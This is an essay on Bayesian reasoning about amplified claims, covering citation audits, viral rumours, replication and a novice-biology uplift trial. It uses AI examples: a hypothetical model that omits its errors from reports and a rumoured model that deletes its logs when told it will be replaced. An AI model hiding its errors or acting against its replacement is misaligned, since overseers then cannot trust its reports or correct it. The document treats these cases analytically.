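Vavova's main example is an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that a video you watched beforehand contained hidden images for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the images found the data compelling. They cannot say which group you were in. She argues that you are not entitled to reply that the therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky, because that reply assumes the judgement in question.

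A calculation shows how much confidence you should lose. Suppose that people who did not see the images find the data compelling 75% of the time if the therapy works and 15% of the time if it does not, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. People who saw them always find the data compelling. With an even chance of being in either group, the ratio for your being convinced is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.875 / 0.575 ≈ 1.5

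If you began with odds of 1:4 (20%), your probability for the claim would now be 28%, instead of the 56% that an uninfluenced reading would justify. The email is serious evidence that you may have made a mistake, but you would still be slightly more confident in the claim than before you saw the data.

Vavova adds that the right correction can go in either direction, depending on how the influence affected the reader. The posts may have led one reader to take the laboratory's scoring on trust, while a reader who dislikes hype may have read the same report looking for reasons to dismiss it. The second reader should become more confident in the report. If neither can tell how the posts affected them, they could ask someone who has not seen the posts to read the report.

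The discovery that a claim was amplified is often too weak to justify changing one's mind at all. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes a historian, Jane, who hears that someone replaced documents with forgeries in one of the more than 800 libraries in her city. This does not justify dropping the conclusion she drew from her own library's documents, but it gives her a reason to telephone the library. Yarandi thinks such a reason recommends checking but does not require it. If the receptionist then tells her that forgeries had replaced more than 90% of the library's historical documents six months before she began her research, she can no longer rely on the documents she used. Learning that a claim about AI went viral is usually like hearing about a forgery somewhere in the city, while learning that the laboratory's scorers misread the logs is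 like hearing from the receptionist.

### Motive

People who call a claim hype often also say who gains from it. In the invented case, a critic might say that the laboratory wants attention and would have announced that its model hides errors whatever the logs contained. A similar charge, that warnings about AI risk are a sales pitch, is common. If the critic is right, the announcement was certain whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should return to 20%. The announcement is then no longer evidence for the claim, but the laboratory's motive is not evidence against it.

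Readers usually can't be sure that a speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose an honest laboratory would publish a result 75% of the time if it is true and 15% of the time if it is false, and the reader is 90% sure that this laboratory would publish it either way. The report is then 0.975/0.915, or about 1.07, times as likely if the result is true as if it is false, which raises a 20% probability that the claim is true to 21%. More suspicion that the laboratory would publish either way brings this ratio closer to 1 but never below it.

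The ratio falls below 1 only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. This can happen. For example, a company might praise its model's honesty only when it has just discovered a problem and wants to distract people. But the critic needs evidence of this pattern, not just evidence that the company profits from praise. Motive can also make a statement more credible. If the laboratory stood to lose customers by admitting that its model hides errors, it would be unlikely to admit this unless the logs supported it.

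The same distinction applies in court. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that the main goal of cross-examination is to defeat a witness's testimony with higher-order evidence, or evidence about how good other evidence is. A lawyer who shows that the only witness to a theft had a grudge against the defendant may win an acquittal without showing that the defendant was somewhere else.

A claim can attract unreliable supporters as well as self-interested ones. Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, examines the suggestion that it is a problem for your belief if someone known to form unreliable beliefs shares it. Such people often help to amplify claims about AI. An account that reposts every dramatic claim about AI is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, so its support is not evidence for or against the claim. Its support would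 count against the claim only if the account were more likely to repost false claims than true ones.

One commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* would heavily discount any argument from a group that stands to make money by it, however good the evidence looks. The commenter imagines a drug company whose scientists work honestly to show that a drug does not cause the side effect most likely to make it fail. Because all their effort goes into that question, they miss a different side effect. This is a good reason to doubt the broad claim that the drug is safe, but it hardly affects the narrow finding about the side effect they did study. Yudkowsky's own rule is that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over speculation about motives. The two positions are compatible if people use motive to decide what to check. A reader who suspects the laboratory of wanting a dramatic result should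 ask how it chose the 100 jobs and whether it ran others that it did not report.

### When prominence was the only reason to believe

A reader can judge an amplified claim to be probably false without counting the amplification against it. For example, a reader might at first give a 20% chance to a different rumour, that a laboratory's model deletes its logs whenever it learns that a newer model will replace it. They then see the rumour everywhere and come to believe it, but when they follow the links, they find only other posts. Their confidence rose above 20% only because of the posts, so they should go back to 20% and may fairly say that the rumour is probably false.

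The low figure comes from what the reader already knew about AI models and would have been the same if nobody had posted the rumour, so returning to it is not overcorrection. If the reader's background knowledge had made the rumour 60% likely, the same discovery would have returned them to 60%, and they should still have thought it probably true. Someone who overcorrects would end up below the starting point in both cases.

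A person whose reason for a belief has been undercut should return to the probability they assigned before they had that reason. Philosophers often say that such a person should withhold belief, which can sound like advice to settle on 50%. That is right for the driver with the severed wire only because a full and an empty tank were equally likely to begin with. If you knew that only 1% of the objects in Pollock's room were red, you should return to 1% when you learn about the red lights.

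How far someone's confidence should fall also depends on what other evidence they have. McBrayer takes up a thought experiment by Richard Joyce in which you discover that a pill made you believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If the pill was your only reason for believing this, you should suspend judgment about who won until you look it up. A historian who has studied the Napoleonic wars and toured the battlefield can largely ignore the pill. In both cases, learning about the pill provides no evidence that Napoleon won.

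### When nobody can find the root evidence

A failed search for root evidence is different, because it can count against the claim itself. If a claim is of a kind that would have left a record, and a competent search finds no record, this is more probable if the claim is false. Assuming that a false claim leaves no record to find, the likelihood ratio is

ratio for finding nothing = 1 − (chance that a true claim left a record × chance that the search would find it)

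Suppose the rumour is that a laboratory published a test in which its model deleted its logs. If the rumour is true, the publication exists, and a careful search might have a 90% chance of finding it. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lower the odds from 1:4 to 1:40, a probability of about 2%. If a hurried search had only a 20% chance of finding the publication, finding nothing would have a ratio of 0.8, and the probability would still be about 17%.

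The result also depends on what the claim is. Someone might say only that the model deletes its logs, which could be true even if nobody had tested for it or the laboratory had kept its result private. If there is only an even chance that a true claim like this would have left a public record, the same careful search has a ratio of 0.55. Starting again from odds of 1:4, the probability falls to 12%, compared with 2% for the claim about a publication. A critic who finds no publication has therefore nearly refuted the claim that there was one, but has much weaker evidence against the claim that the model deletes its logs.

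Amplification can make a failed search more informative. As a rumour becomes more prominent, more people look for its source, and someone who knows of a record is more likely to produce it. Another commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* similarly argues that if most of humanity has searched for a good argument for something and failed to find one, that is strong evidence against it. But this holds only if people search in different places, because a thousand readers who type the same words into the same search engine will find little more than one reader would.

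## When amplification does point to error

The thousand posts in the invented case leave the odds unchanged only if a true result and a false one were equally likely to attract them, and often they are not. Someone who makes up a claim can make it as exciting as they like, while someone who reports a test is limited to what happened in it. If exciting claims spread best, a claim's spread is some evidence that it is false.

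How much evidence depends on what can be called the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = chance that a false claim of this kind spreads / chance that a true one spreads

Learning that a claim spread divides the odds in its favour by this ratio. If 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones spread, the ratio is 1.5. The laboratory's report had brought the reader to odds of 5:4, or 56%. Dividing by 1.5 gives 5:6, or 45%, a modest drop that leaves the reader far above the 20% they started from. The report multiplied the odds by 5, so the ratio would have to exceed 5 for a popular report to leave the claim less credible than no report at all.

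Anyone who counts popularity against a claim also has to count obscurity in its favour. On the same figures, 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones fail to spread. If nobody had repeated the laboratory's report, the reader should therefore have raised their confidence in it from 56% to 65%.

### True and false rumours on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence on this ratio. It covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 that spread rumours six fact-checking organisations had investigated. A cascade here is an original tweet and its retweets, whether or not the people retweeting ignored their own evidence. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories, after allowing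 for the original account's age, activity, followers and verified status. Removing bots did not change the main results.

If 1.7 were the amplification ratio, the reader's confidence would fall from 56% to 42%. But a preference for false claims at each step compounds over a long chain. If each person who receives a false claim passes it to one other person with probability 0.85, and a true claim with probability 0.5, the ratio for a single step is 1.7. The chance of lasting ten steps is about 20% for the false claim and 0.1% for the true one, a ratio of about 200. Real retweeting is messier, but the example shows why a claim that reached a huge audience through one long chain deserves more suspicion than a claim a few people shared.

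However, a reader who sees a claim everywhere is usually seeing many chains at once. Vosoughi and colleagues found that true rumours were more likely than false ones to have more than 1,000 separate chains, each started by someone who tweeted the story without retweeting anyone. The ratio for whole claims could therefore be lower than the ratio for single chains. An earlier analysis of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones were shared more on average, though Vosoughi and colleagues do not consider it definitive because it was smaller and ended before false news surged.

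In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander reanalysed the Twitter data. The original paper had reported that false news spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly". These are not four separate findings, because a cascade that reaches more people will usually also be deeper and broader. When Juul and Ugander compared samples of true and false cascades with identical sizes, the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. The method does not erase every difference, since cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news still differed in shape after the same treatment.

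Simple models of contagion suggest why this happened. Suppose two stories each reach four people, one passing down a line from person to person and the other going from one person to three friends. Juul explains in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that in a standard epidemic model, both patterns require exactly three infections and four recoveries. A more infectious story is more likely to reach four people, but among stories that do, infectiousness doesn't affect which pattern they follow. The Twitter data are consistent with true and false news spreading by much the same process, with false news being more infectious.

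Given the reanalysis, a reader who knows how many people a story reached learns almost nothing more about its truth from whether it travelled through long chains or large hubs. But false stories are still more likely to reach any given size, so the amplification ratio for these cascades is still above 1. The finding about size is also more secure, because counting the people in a cascade does not require knowing who got the story from whom. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to reconstruct those paths, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that this reconstruction relies on many assumptions and becomes more error-prone as cascades grow.

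After a few retellings, some readers took the reanalysis, which corrected part of a famous result, as evidence that the whole result was false. The journalist Engber (2022), in *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*, apologised for spreading this mistake about the original paper, which other academic papers had by then cited about 5,000 times. According to Lapointe, in *Does False News Travel Faster?*, Juul and Ugander said they had not refuted anything, and another writer who had cited them corrected his article within a day.

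### From rumours to technical reports

A ratio estimated from rumours may not hold for a laboratory's report. Fact-checkers investigate stories that someone doubts, and plenty of true information never becomes a rumour. Marginal Revolution's *Does fake news spread faster on Twitter?* (2018) pointed out that most people are convinced that 2 + 2 = 4, but probably not because of a cascade. Vosoughi and colleagues addressed part of this problem by having three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection algorithm had selected that sample, so it too provides little evidence about claims that spread in other ways.

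Choosing posts differently can reverse the result. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) used posts that ordinary users had chosen to fact-check in Birdwatch, a Twitter pilot programme. Misleading posts received an estimated 36.62% fewer retweets than the others. This may be partly because these users tended to check influential accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers tended to check less influential ones. If the laboratory's report resembled the Birdwatch posts more than the rumours, its popularity would be weak evidence that it was true.

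Technical reports differ from both samples in ways that could raise or lower the ratio. A laboratory puts its name to its result and describes its test, and some readers know enough to object to a bad test, which should limit the spread of false claims. But most people who repost the result will not read the report, and the laboratory's name may reassure them more than a stranger's would. The citation records of papers that later failed to replicate are a closer comparison to technical reports than anything on Twitter.

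Even a ratio taken from technical reports could mislead a reader who has already allowed for whatever makes false claims spread. The leading candidate for that cause is novelty. Vosoughi and colleagues compared rumours with the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours were more novel and drew more surprised replies. They did not claim that novelty caused the retweets, but an economic model in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) suggests one reason it might. In the model, people enjoy sharing very interesting stories, so they may share them even when they are relatively likely to be false.

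Suppose 20 of 100 surprising claims about AI are true, as are 80 of 100 unsurprising ones. Surprising claims spread 60% of the time and unsurprising ones 20% of the time, regardless of truth. Then 52 of the 100 false claims spread but only 28 of the 100 true ones, which gives an amplification ratio of nearly 1.9. Among surprising claims alone, however, the ratio is 1. A reader who gave the laboratory's claim a 20% chance because it was surprising would discount it twice for that if they also divided its odds by 1.9 when it spread. The relevant ratio is the one for claims that seemed equally plausible beforehand.

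### Selection for striking results

Feedback that favours striking results can also distort the size of a true claim. Suppose that many research groups test a new training method that really does raise an AI model's score by 10 points. Their measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them fall between 0 and 20. Only results above 20 attract any publicity. About 16% of the groups get such a result, and the average of their results is

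10 + 10 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 25

Here 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, one standard deviation above the mean, and 0.159 is the area under the curve beyond the cut-off. People who follow the publicity will correctly believe that the method works, but they will think it works 2.5 times as well as it does. This can happen even if every group reported its own result accurately. Developers who publicise only their model's best benchmark results create a similar bias.

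Suppose someone repeats one of the publicised tests and reports the result whatever it is. On average they will find a gain of 10 points. They will find a gain of less than 20 about 84% of the time, and about 16% of the time the method will appear to do harm. A critic could truthfully say that most replications fell well short of the original results, and then wrongly conclude that the method is useless.

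A useless method, with a true gain of zero, would also sometimes clear the bar, and its publicised results would average about 24. The size of the publicised gain therefore barely distinguishes it from the method that works. But the useless method produces a result above 20 only 2.3% of the time, compared with 16% for the working one, so the amplification ratio is about one seventh. Passing the filter is therefore good evidence that a method has some gain, even though the filter makes the publicised gain far too large.

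Whether most publicised methods work also depends on what share of all new methods work. If one new method in ten gives a 10-point gain and the rest do nothing, about 44% of the results above 20 come from methods that work. A critic who called a publicised method useless would then be right about 56% of the time. But a publicised method would still have a 44% chance of working, compared with 10% for new methods overall.

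Selection inflates results most when the true effect is small compared with the noise and the bar for attention is high. If the true gain were 30 points instead of 10, 84% of the groups would clear the bar, and the results of those groups would average about 33.

The laboratory's result could have been selected in a similar way. Suppose that ten laboratories each ran 100 jobs on models that leave out their errors 8% of the time, and that only the most alarming figure went viral. The highest of the ten figures would, by chance alone, average about 12%, which is what the invented laboratory reported. A reader who learned of the other nine tests should lower their estimate from 12% towards 8%, but would have no reason to think that the model always lists its errors. This kind of selection tends to exaggerate a result, and critics who conclude from it that the result is false have usually gone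 further than the evidence allows.

### Automated research pipelines

Researchers have begun to automate several steps at which selection can happen. "AI scientist" systems search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments, write papers and use automated reviewers to decide which ideas to pursue. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) models how such a system could compound the existing preference for positive findings.

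The model starts from the "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, a large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

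Three multipliers then represent the steps of the pipeline. Retrieval multiplies the bias by 1.4, because a search for a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it. Generation multiplies it by 1.3, because language models turn mixed evidence into a confident summary. Evaluation multiplies it by 1.2, because automated reviewers reward fluent, novel and positive claims. The product is

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

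All three multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan chose them with related findings in mind, but nobody measured them in a working AI scientist. The 1.4 multiplier draws on research in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. That research measured publication, not retrieval, and Chauhan does not treat the 40 points as equivalent to a multiplier of 1.4. The 1.3 multiplier draws on a finding that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of their summaries, and the 1.2 multiplier draws on biases in how models judge text.

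Chauhan also tries lower multipliers. Values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give a product of 1.52, and setting all three to 1.1 gives 1.33. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the exact numbers, only on all three being above 1. The model excludes values below 1 by definition, so it cannot represent a reviewer that penalises weak evidence. Multiplying the values also assumes that the biases are independent. Chauhan thinks they probably reinforce one another, which would make the true figure higher.

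The product is an index, not a probability, and it is hard to say what a bias 2.18 times as large would look like. Multiplying the psychology gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. One way to interpret the number is to apply it to odds. If 92% of the records in a literature are positive, the odds of a positive record are 11.5:1, and multiplying by 2.18 raises them to about 25:1. The system would then work from evidence that was 96% positive. On this reading, the pipeline hides about half of the negative results in the literature.

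A pipeline can favor positive findings without favoring false ones. If it promotes true and false positive findings equally, its amplification ratio is 1. The ratio would rise above 1 if the automated reviewers rewarded novelty and false findings were more novel than true ones. A system that misses negative results also loses a way to tell true claims from false ones, because failed replications normally hold back false claims more. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A system that retrieved only the early positive studies could propose new treatments based on the idea, even though a large multi-laboratory replication had found little support for it.

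Two tests give more direct evidence that language models overlook signs of error. Chauhan cites one in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None mentioned the problems. In the other test, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

The bias could grow if the output of these systems enters the literature that later systems read. One AI system might publish a claim, a second might cite it as prior evidence, and the claim might then seem confirmed although nobody had run another experiment. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering" and acknowledges inferring it from how the systems are built, without direct evidence that it has happened.

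## Claims that spread by citation

Chauhan had no direct evidence that AI systems make one another's claims appear confirmed. But human authors have done this for decades, and anyone can trace it through their reference lists.

To audit a claim, a researcher collects the documents that state it and builds a network that links each document to those it cites in support of the claim. The researcher then follows every path of citations to its end. Some paths end at a document with data on the claim. Others end at a document that states the claim but gives no data or citation. The rest reach a dead end, a document cited for the claim that does not contain it.

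Citation paths multiply much faster than evidence. Suppose ten articles cite one review for the claim that the laboratory's model leaves out its errors, and the review cites the laboratory's report. These 11 citations form 21 paths: ten from the articles to the review, ten from the articles through the review to the report, and one from the review to the report. If the review had instead cited two older reviews, each of which cited the report, there would be 14 citations and 56 paths, but the only data would still come from the laboratory's 100 jobs.

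### A claim about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind a medical claim. Many papers state that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim. The 675 citations among them formed more than 220,000 chains, or paths, supporting it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold and the number of supporting paths 777-fold. Four reviews by one research group, none of which contained data on the claim, lay on 95% of all the paths.

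Four influential papers from one laboratory reported data supporting the claim, and six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Yet the six papers received only 6% of the citations to data, even though nobody published a rebuttal of them. Greenberg calls this pattern citation bias.

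Other distortions changed what a source had reported. Greenberg calls it citation diversion when an author cites a paper but alters its meaning. Three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Within ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supporting paths. In citation transmutation, authors present a hypothesis as fact without new data. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that they came first. Of the 37 citations for that idea, nine were to papers that did not address it. Some authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers.

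Citation bias matters most for judging whether the claim is true, because the neglected papers contain evidence against it. Someone who had read only the four supporting papers should become less confident after reading the other six, because of what those laboratories found in patients' muscles. Those findings would count just as much against the claim if it had never become popular. The 220,000 paths show only that the claim's popularity adds little to the original data. Greenberg notes that the audit involved no experiments on whether the claim was true and that many widely repeated biomedical beliefs rest on sound data.

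### Two figures about irrigation

*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) audits the sources of two claims, then checks the numbers separately, because a badly sourced claim can still be right. The first claim is that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops, and the second is that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Both figures influence policy. The World Bank, for example, has used the 70% figure to argue that farming will have to give up water to industry and households.

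The audit covered 3,693 documents published since 1966. About 30% of the documents in each network were the last link in a chain of citations, which made it look as if many sources had confirmed the figures independently. But only about 1.5% of the documents cited to support them provided original data. For the crop figure, 40% of citation paths reached a dead end and another 40% ended at a document that asserted the number without support. For the water figure, each share was 30%. At least six citations for the crop figure lead to a 2014 United Nations report that does not contain it.

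(These percentages are probably rougher than they look. The formula in the methods section counts documents with at least one such path, not the paths themselves, so a document that cites a good source and a bad one would count as badly sourced.)

The oldest data that Puy and colleagues found for the crop figure came from a book by L'vovich, first published in 1974. L'vovich estimated that irrigation would have to supply 40% of the world's grain in the year 2000. This was a forecast for grain, not a measurement of all crops, and only one document in the network cited the book. Transmutation, where a hedged figure such as "approximately 70%" becomes a flat one, occurred in about 9% of paths, and the reverse occurred in about 8%.

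None of this reveals how much irrigation really produces. To find out, Puy and colleagues recalculated the figures from the available datasets and models. For crops, they used wheat and maize, and worked out

share from irrigation = irrigated area × irrigated yield / (irrigated area × irrigated yield + rain-fed area × rain-fed yield)

Suppose the world has 350 million hectares of irrigated land that yields 4.5 tonnes per hectare, while rain-fed land yields 3.5 tonnes. Irrigated land then produces 39% of the total if there are 700 million hectares of rain-fed land, but only 22% if there are 1,600 million. Published estimates of the rain-fed area differ by that much, which accounts for nearly 80% of the uncertainty in the result. Puy and colleagues repeated the calculation with many combinations of plausible values, and did something similar for water.

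| | Share of crops | Share of water withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in circulation | 40% | 70% |
| Citation paths ending without data | About 80% | About 60% |
| Full range of the recalculation | 18–50% | 45–90% |
| Middle 95% of simulations | 23–44% | 70–85% |

Both amplified figures fall inside their ranges, but at opposite ends. The crop figure is near the top, higher than 80% of simulation results. The water figure is at the bottom of the middle 95%, lower than nearly all of them. A reader who assumed that amplified numbers must be exaggerated would have lowered both figures, which would have been right for crops but wrong for water. They could not have learned this from the citation audit, because both figures had spread in much the same way.

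The audit showed that the figures had weak support, and the recalculation showed that they were far too precise. The looser claim that irrigation uses the most water is still well supported, since irrigation was consistently the largest user in the recalculation. The recalculated ranges are probably too narrow, because the models behind the water estimates all use the same map of irrigated land and share any errors in it, just as the twenty research groups shared any errors in the 100 logs they all rescored.

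### Citation counts and failed replications

The irrigation audit compared only two claims. Estimating an amplification ratio for research requires many independently tested findings and a record of how widely each spread. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, assembled such a set from three large replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 80 papers they analysed, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. After the failures became public, only 12% of new citations to these papers mentioned the failure to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results, but acknowledge that their data cannot show this.

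UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, soon distorted their finding in turn, announcing that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less". On Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) pointed out that 153 was the difference between two averages, not a ratio. Papers in the data had about 440 citations on average, so the ratio was probably closer to 1.4. The press release was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, but its mistake is not evidence against the paper's smaller claim.

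*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) gives better reasons to question the smaller claim. It reanalysed the data and found no relationship between replication and citations in any of the original fields. Raff objected that the original statistical model assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean, when the mean was 438 and the variance was over 500,000. He also objected to pooling fields with different citation rates. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had partly allowed for both problems by using robust standard errors and adjusting for differences between the three projects. The disagreement remains open, partly because the samples also differed. Raff found 139 papers in the shared data and could not work out which 80 the original analysis had used.

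Raff also examined medicine and machine learning, where papers that others could reproduce received more citations. If this holds for AI research in general, the amplification ratio for machine learning papers is below 1, and a heavily cited result is slightly more likely to be right than a rarely cited one. But Raff chose many of the machine learning papers based on his own interests, so they may not be typical.

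A failed replication also does not prove that a finding is false. Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the blog post, objected to sorting papers into two kinds based on a single replication attempt for each. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* traces the citations of a *Nature* paper on cell death that its authors retracted after other groups could not reproduce it. Two later papers by independent researchers suggested that the original result was right.

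A paper's citations fall only slightly after it fails to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, and estimated that each received about 21 citations a year afterwards instead of the 24 it would otherwise have received. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimated a drop of only 5% to 9% among 98 articles, which it could not distinguish from zero. If a failed replication changes citations this little, a paper's citation count is a poor guide to whether it has failed to replicate. For research papers, a reader has no good reason to assume an amplification ratio far from 1.

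### Open-weight models and biological weapons

A chain of citations can lead to real data that isn't evidence for the claim. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes an audit of 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies had plenty of data on how long patients lived after the operation, but no comparable patients who had gone without it. The one small study that made a comparison, and questioned the benefit, received two citations. Surgeons tend to choose patients whose cancer is progressing slowly, and many of those patients might have lived as long without the operation. When researchers used a cancer registry to model the survival of similar patients, they estimated that 50–55% would live five years, compared with about 40% in two of the surgical studies.

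An audit of a claim about AI also found that the main problem was a missing comparison. Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, which lets users remove the developer's safeguards. By 2023, several policy papers were warning that such models could help people without training make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, published that year, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed all the citations about biological risk that they could find in one of these papers, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

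The policy paper cited one experiment directly, and also cited a discussion paper and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, both of which cited the same experiment. In it, three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them relevant information. But no group tried to find the same information with only a search engine. The disputed claim was that chatbots help more than existing sources do, and the students could have gotten these answers whether or not that was true. The experiment's likelihood ratio for that claim was therefore close to 1, and additional citations did not change it.

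The audit also found something like citation diversion. According to 1a3orn, the policy paper cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds", but the report mentioned only some compounds that were publicly available online.

1a3orn thought the best evidence in the set came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the company concluded that models without safeguards could speed up someone's misuse of biology compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two to three years. Citations that lead back to this judgement do reach an original source, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not publish the data. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statement "more than zero evidence" but too little to base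 a policy on.

A second experiment, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked a group that used only a search engine. One co-author, who comments as a_g, accepted some of the criticisms and conceded that the experiment did not show that current open models raised the risk for non-experts, but stood by the warning about future models.

Other commenters thought 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper by introducing it as an argument for banning powerful open models. According to a footnote, the paper claimed only that developers should assess the risks and be willing to keep a model closed if these outweigh the benefits, not that existing models were already too risky. Weak experiments on 2023 models do not refute a forecast about later models. One commenter also argued, without relying on any of the experiments, that a model able to help substantially with curing cancer would probably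 be able to help with weapons too.

A reader who had treated the policy paper's citations as independent confirmations should have lost much of their confidence after the audit. The remaining evidence was one company's unpublished judgement and general arguments about what more capable models could do. Neither is strong evidence about novices, but the audit provided no evidence that the models were harmless.

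### A trial with a control group

The missing comparison came from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know which group had produced them. Most earlier studies had tested only planning or finding information, and the few that involved laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

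Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

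Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Before the trial, they had assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of about 2.1. The trial makes an effect that large look unlikely but does not rule it out.

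So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. A non-significant result would therefore occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% of the time if it had no effect, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a 40% chance. The same calculation for a tripling versus no effect gives the tripling a 22% chance.

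The trial is evidence against the claim that access to a mid-2025 chatbot is enough to turn most novices into competent virologists, since about 95% of the novices with access did not complete the core tasks. It mildly supports the weaker claim that these chatbots help novices somewhat. The popular claim was probably exaggerated, but dismissing it entirely because of the 2023 audit would have gone too far.

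The trial provides only indirect evidence about open-weight models, because all the models came from companies that keep their best models' weights private. Running them without classifiers made them more like an open model whose user has removed its safeguards. If the open models available at the time were less capable, they would probably have helped novices less. But the participants may not have got the most out of the models, since they had only four hours of training and 40% never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out some difficulties of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

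Anthropic's 2023 forecast of serious risk within two to three years also remains unsettled. The trial took place near the start of that period, and AI models have improved a lot since. A direct test of the claim about open models would require a new trial with current open-weight models and many more participants. If 6.6% of people again succeeded with the internet alone, each group would need roughly 440 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

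## Capability claims and benchmark scores

A trial with almost 900 participants would be slow and expensive, so most claims about what AI models can do rest on benchmark scores. Attention can affect these scores because developers run a popular benchmark again on every new model, and by then its popularity may have changed how they train the model and which of the benchmark's results they publish. Attention could not affect the invented laboratory's 100 jobs in this way, because the laboratory finished them before anyone posted about them.

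### How attention inflates a score

Developers train language models on text from the internet, and the more people discuss a benchmark, the more copies of its questions and answers that text is likely to contain. Researchers also leak questions by typing them into commercial chatbots. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT within a year (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor, *Frontier Lag*, 2026). Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model has trained on its questions, and such a model may recall the answers instead of working them out.

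The effect on the score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model can work out a share a of the questions, a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model recalls every leaked answer. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

inflation = score − a = c × (1 − a)

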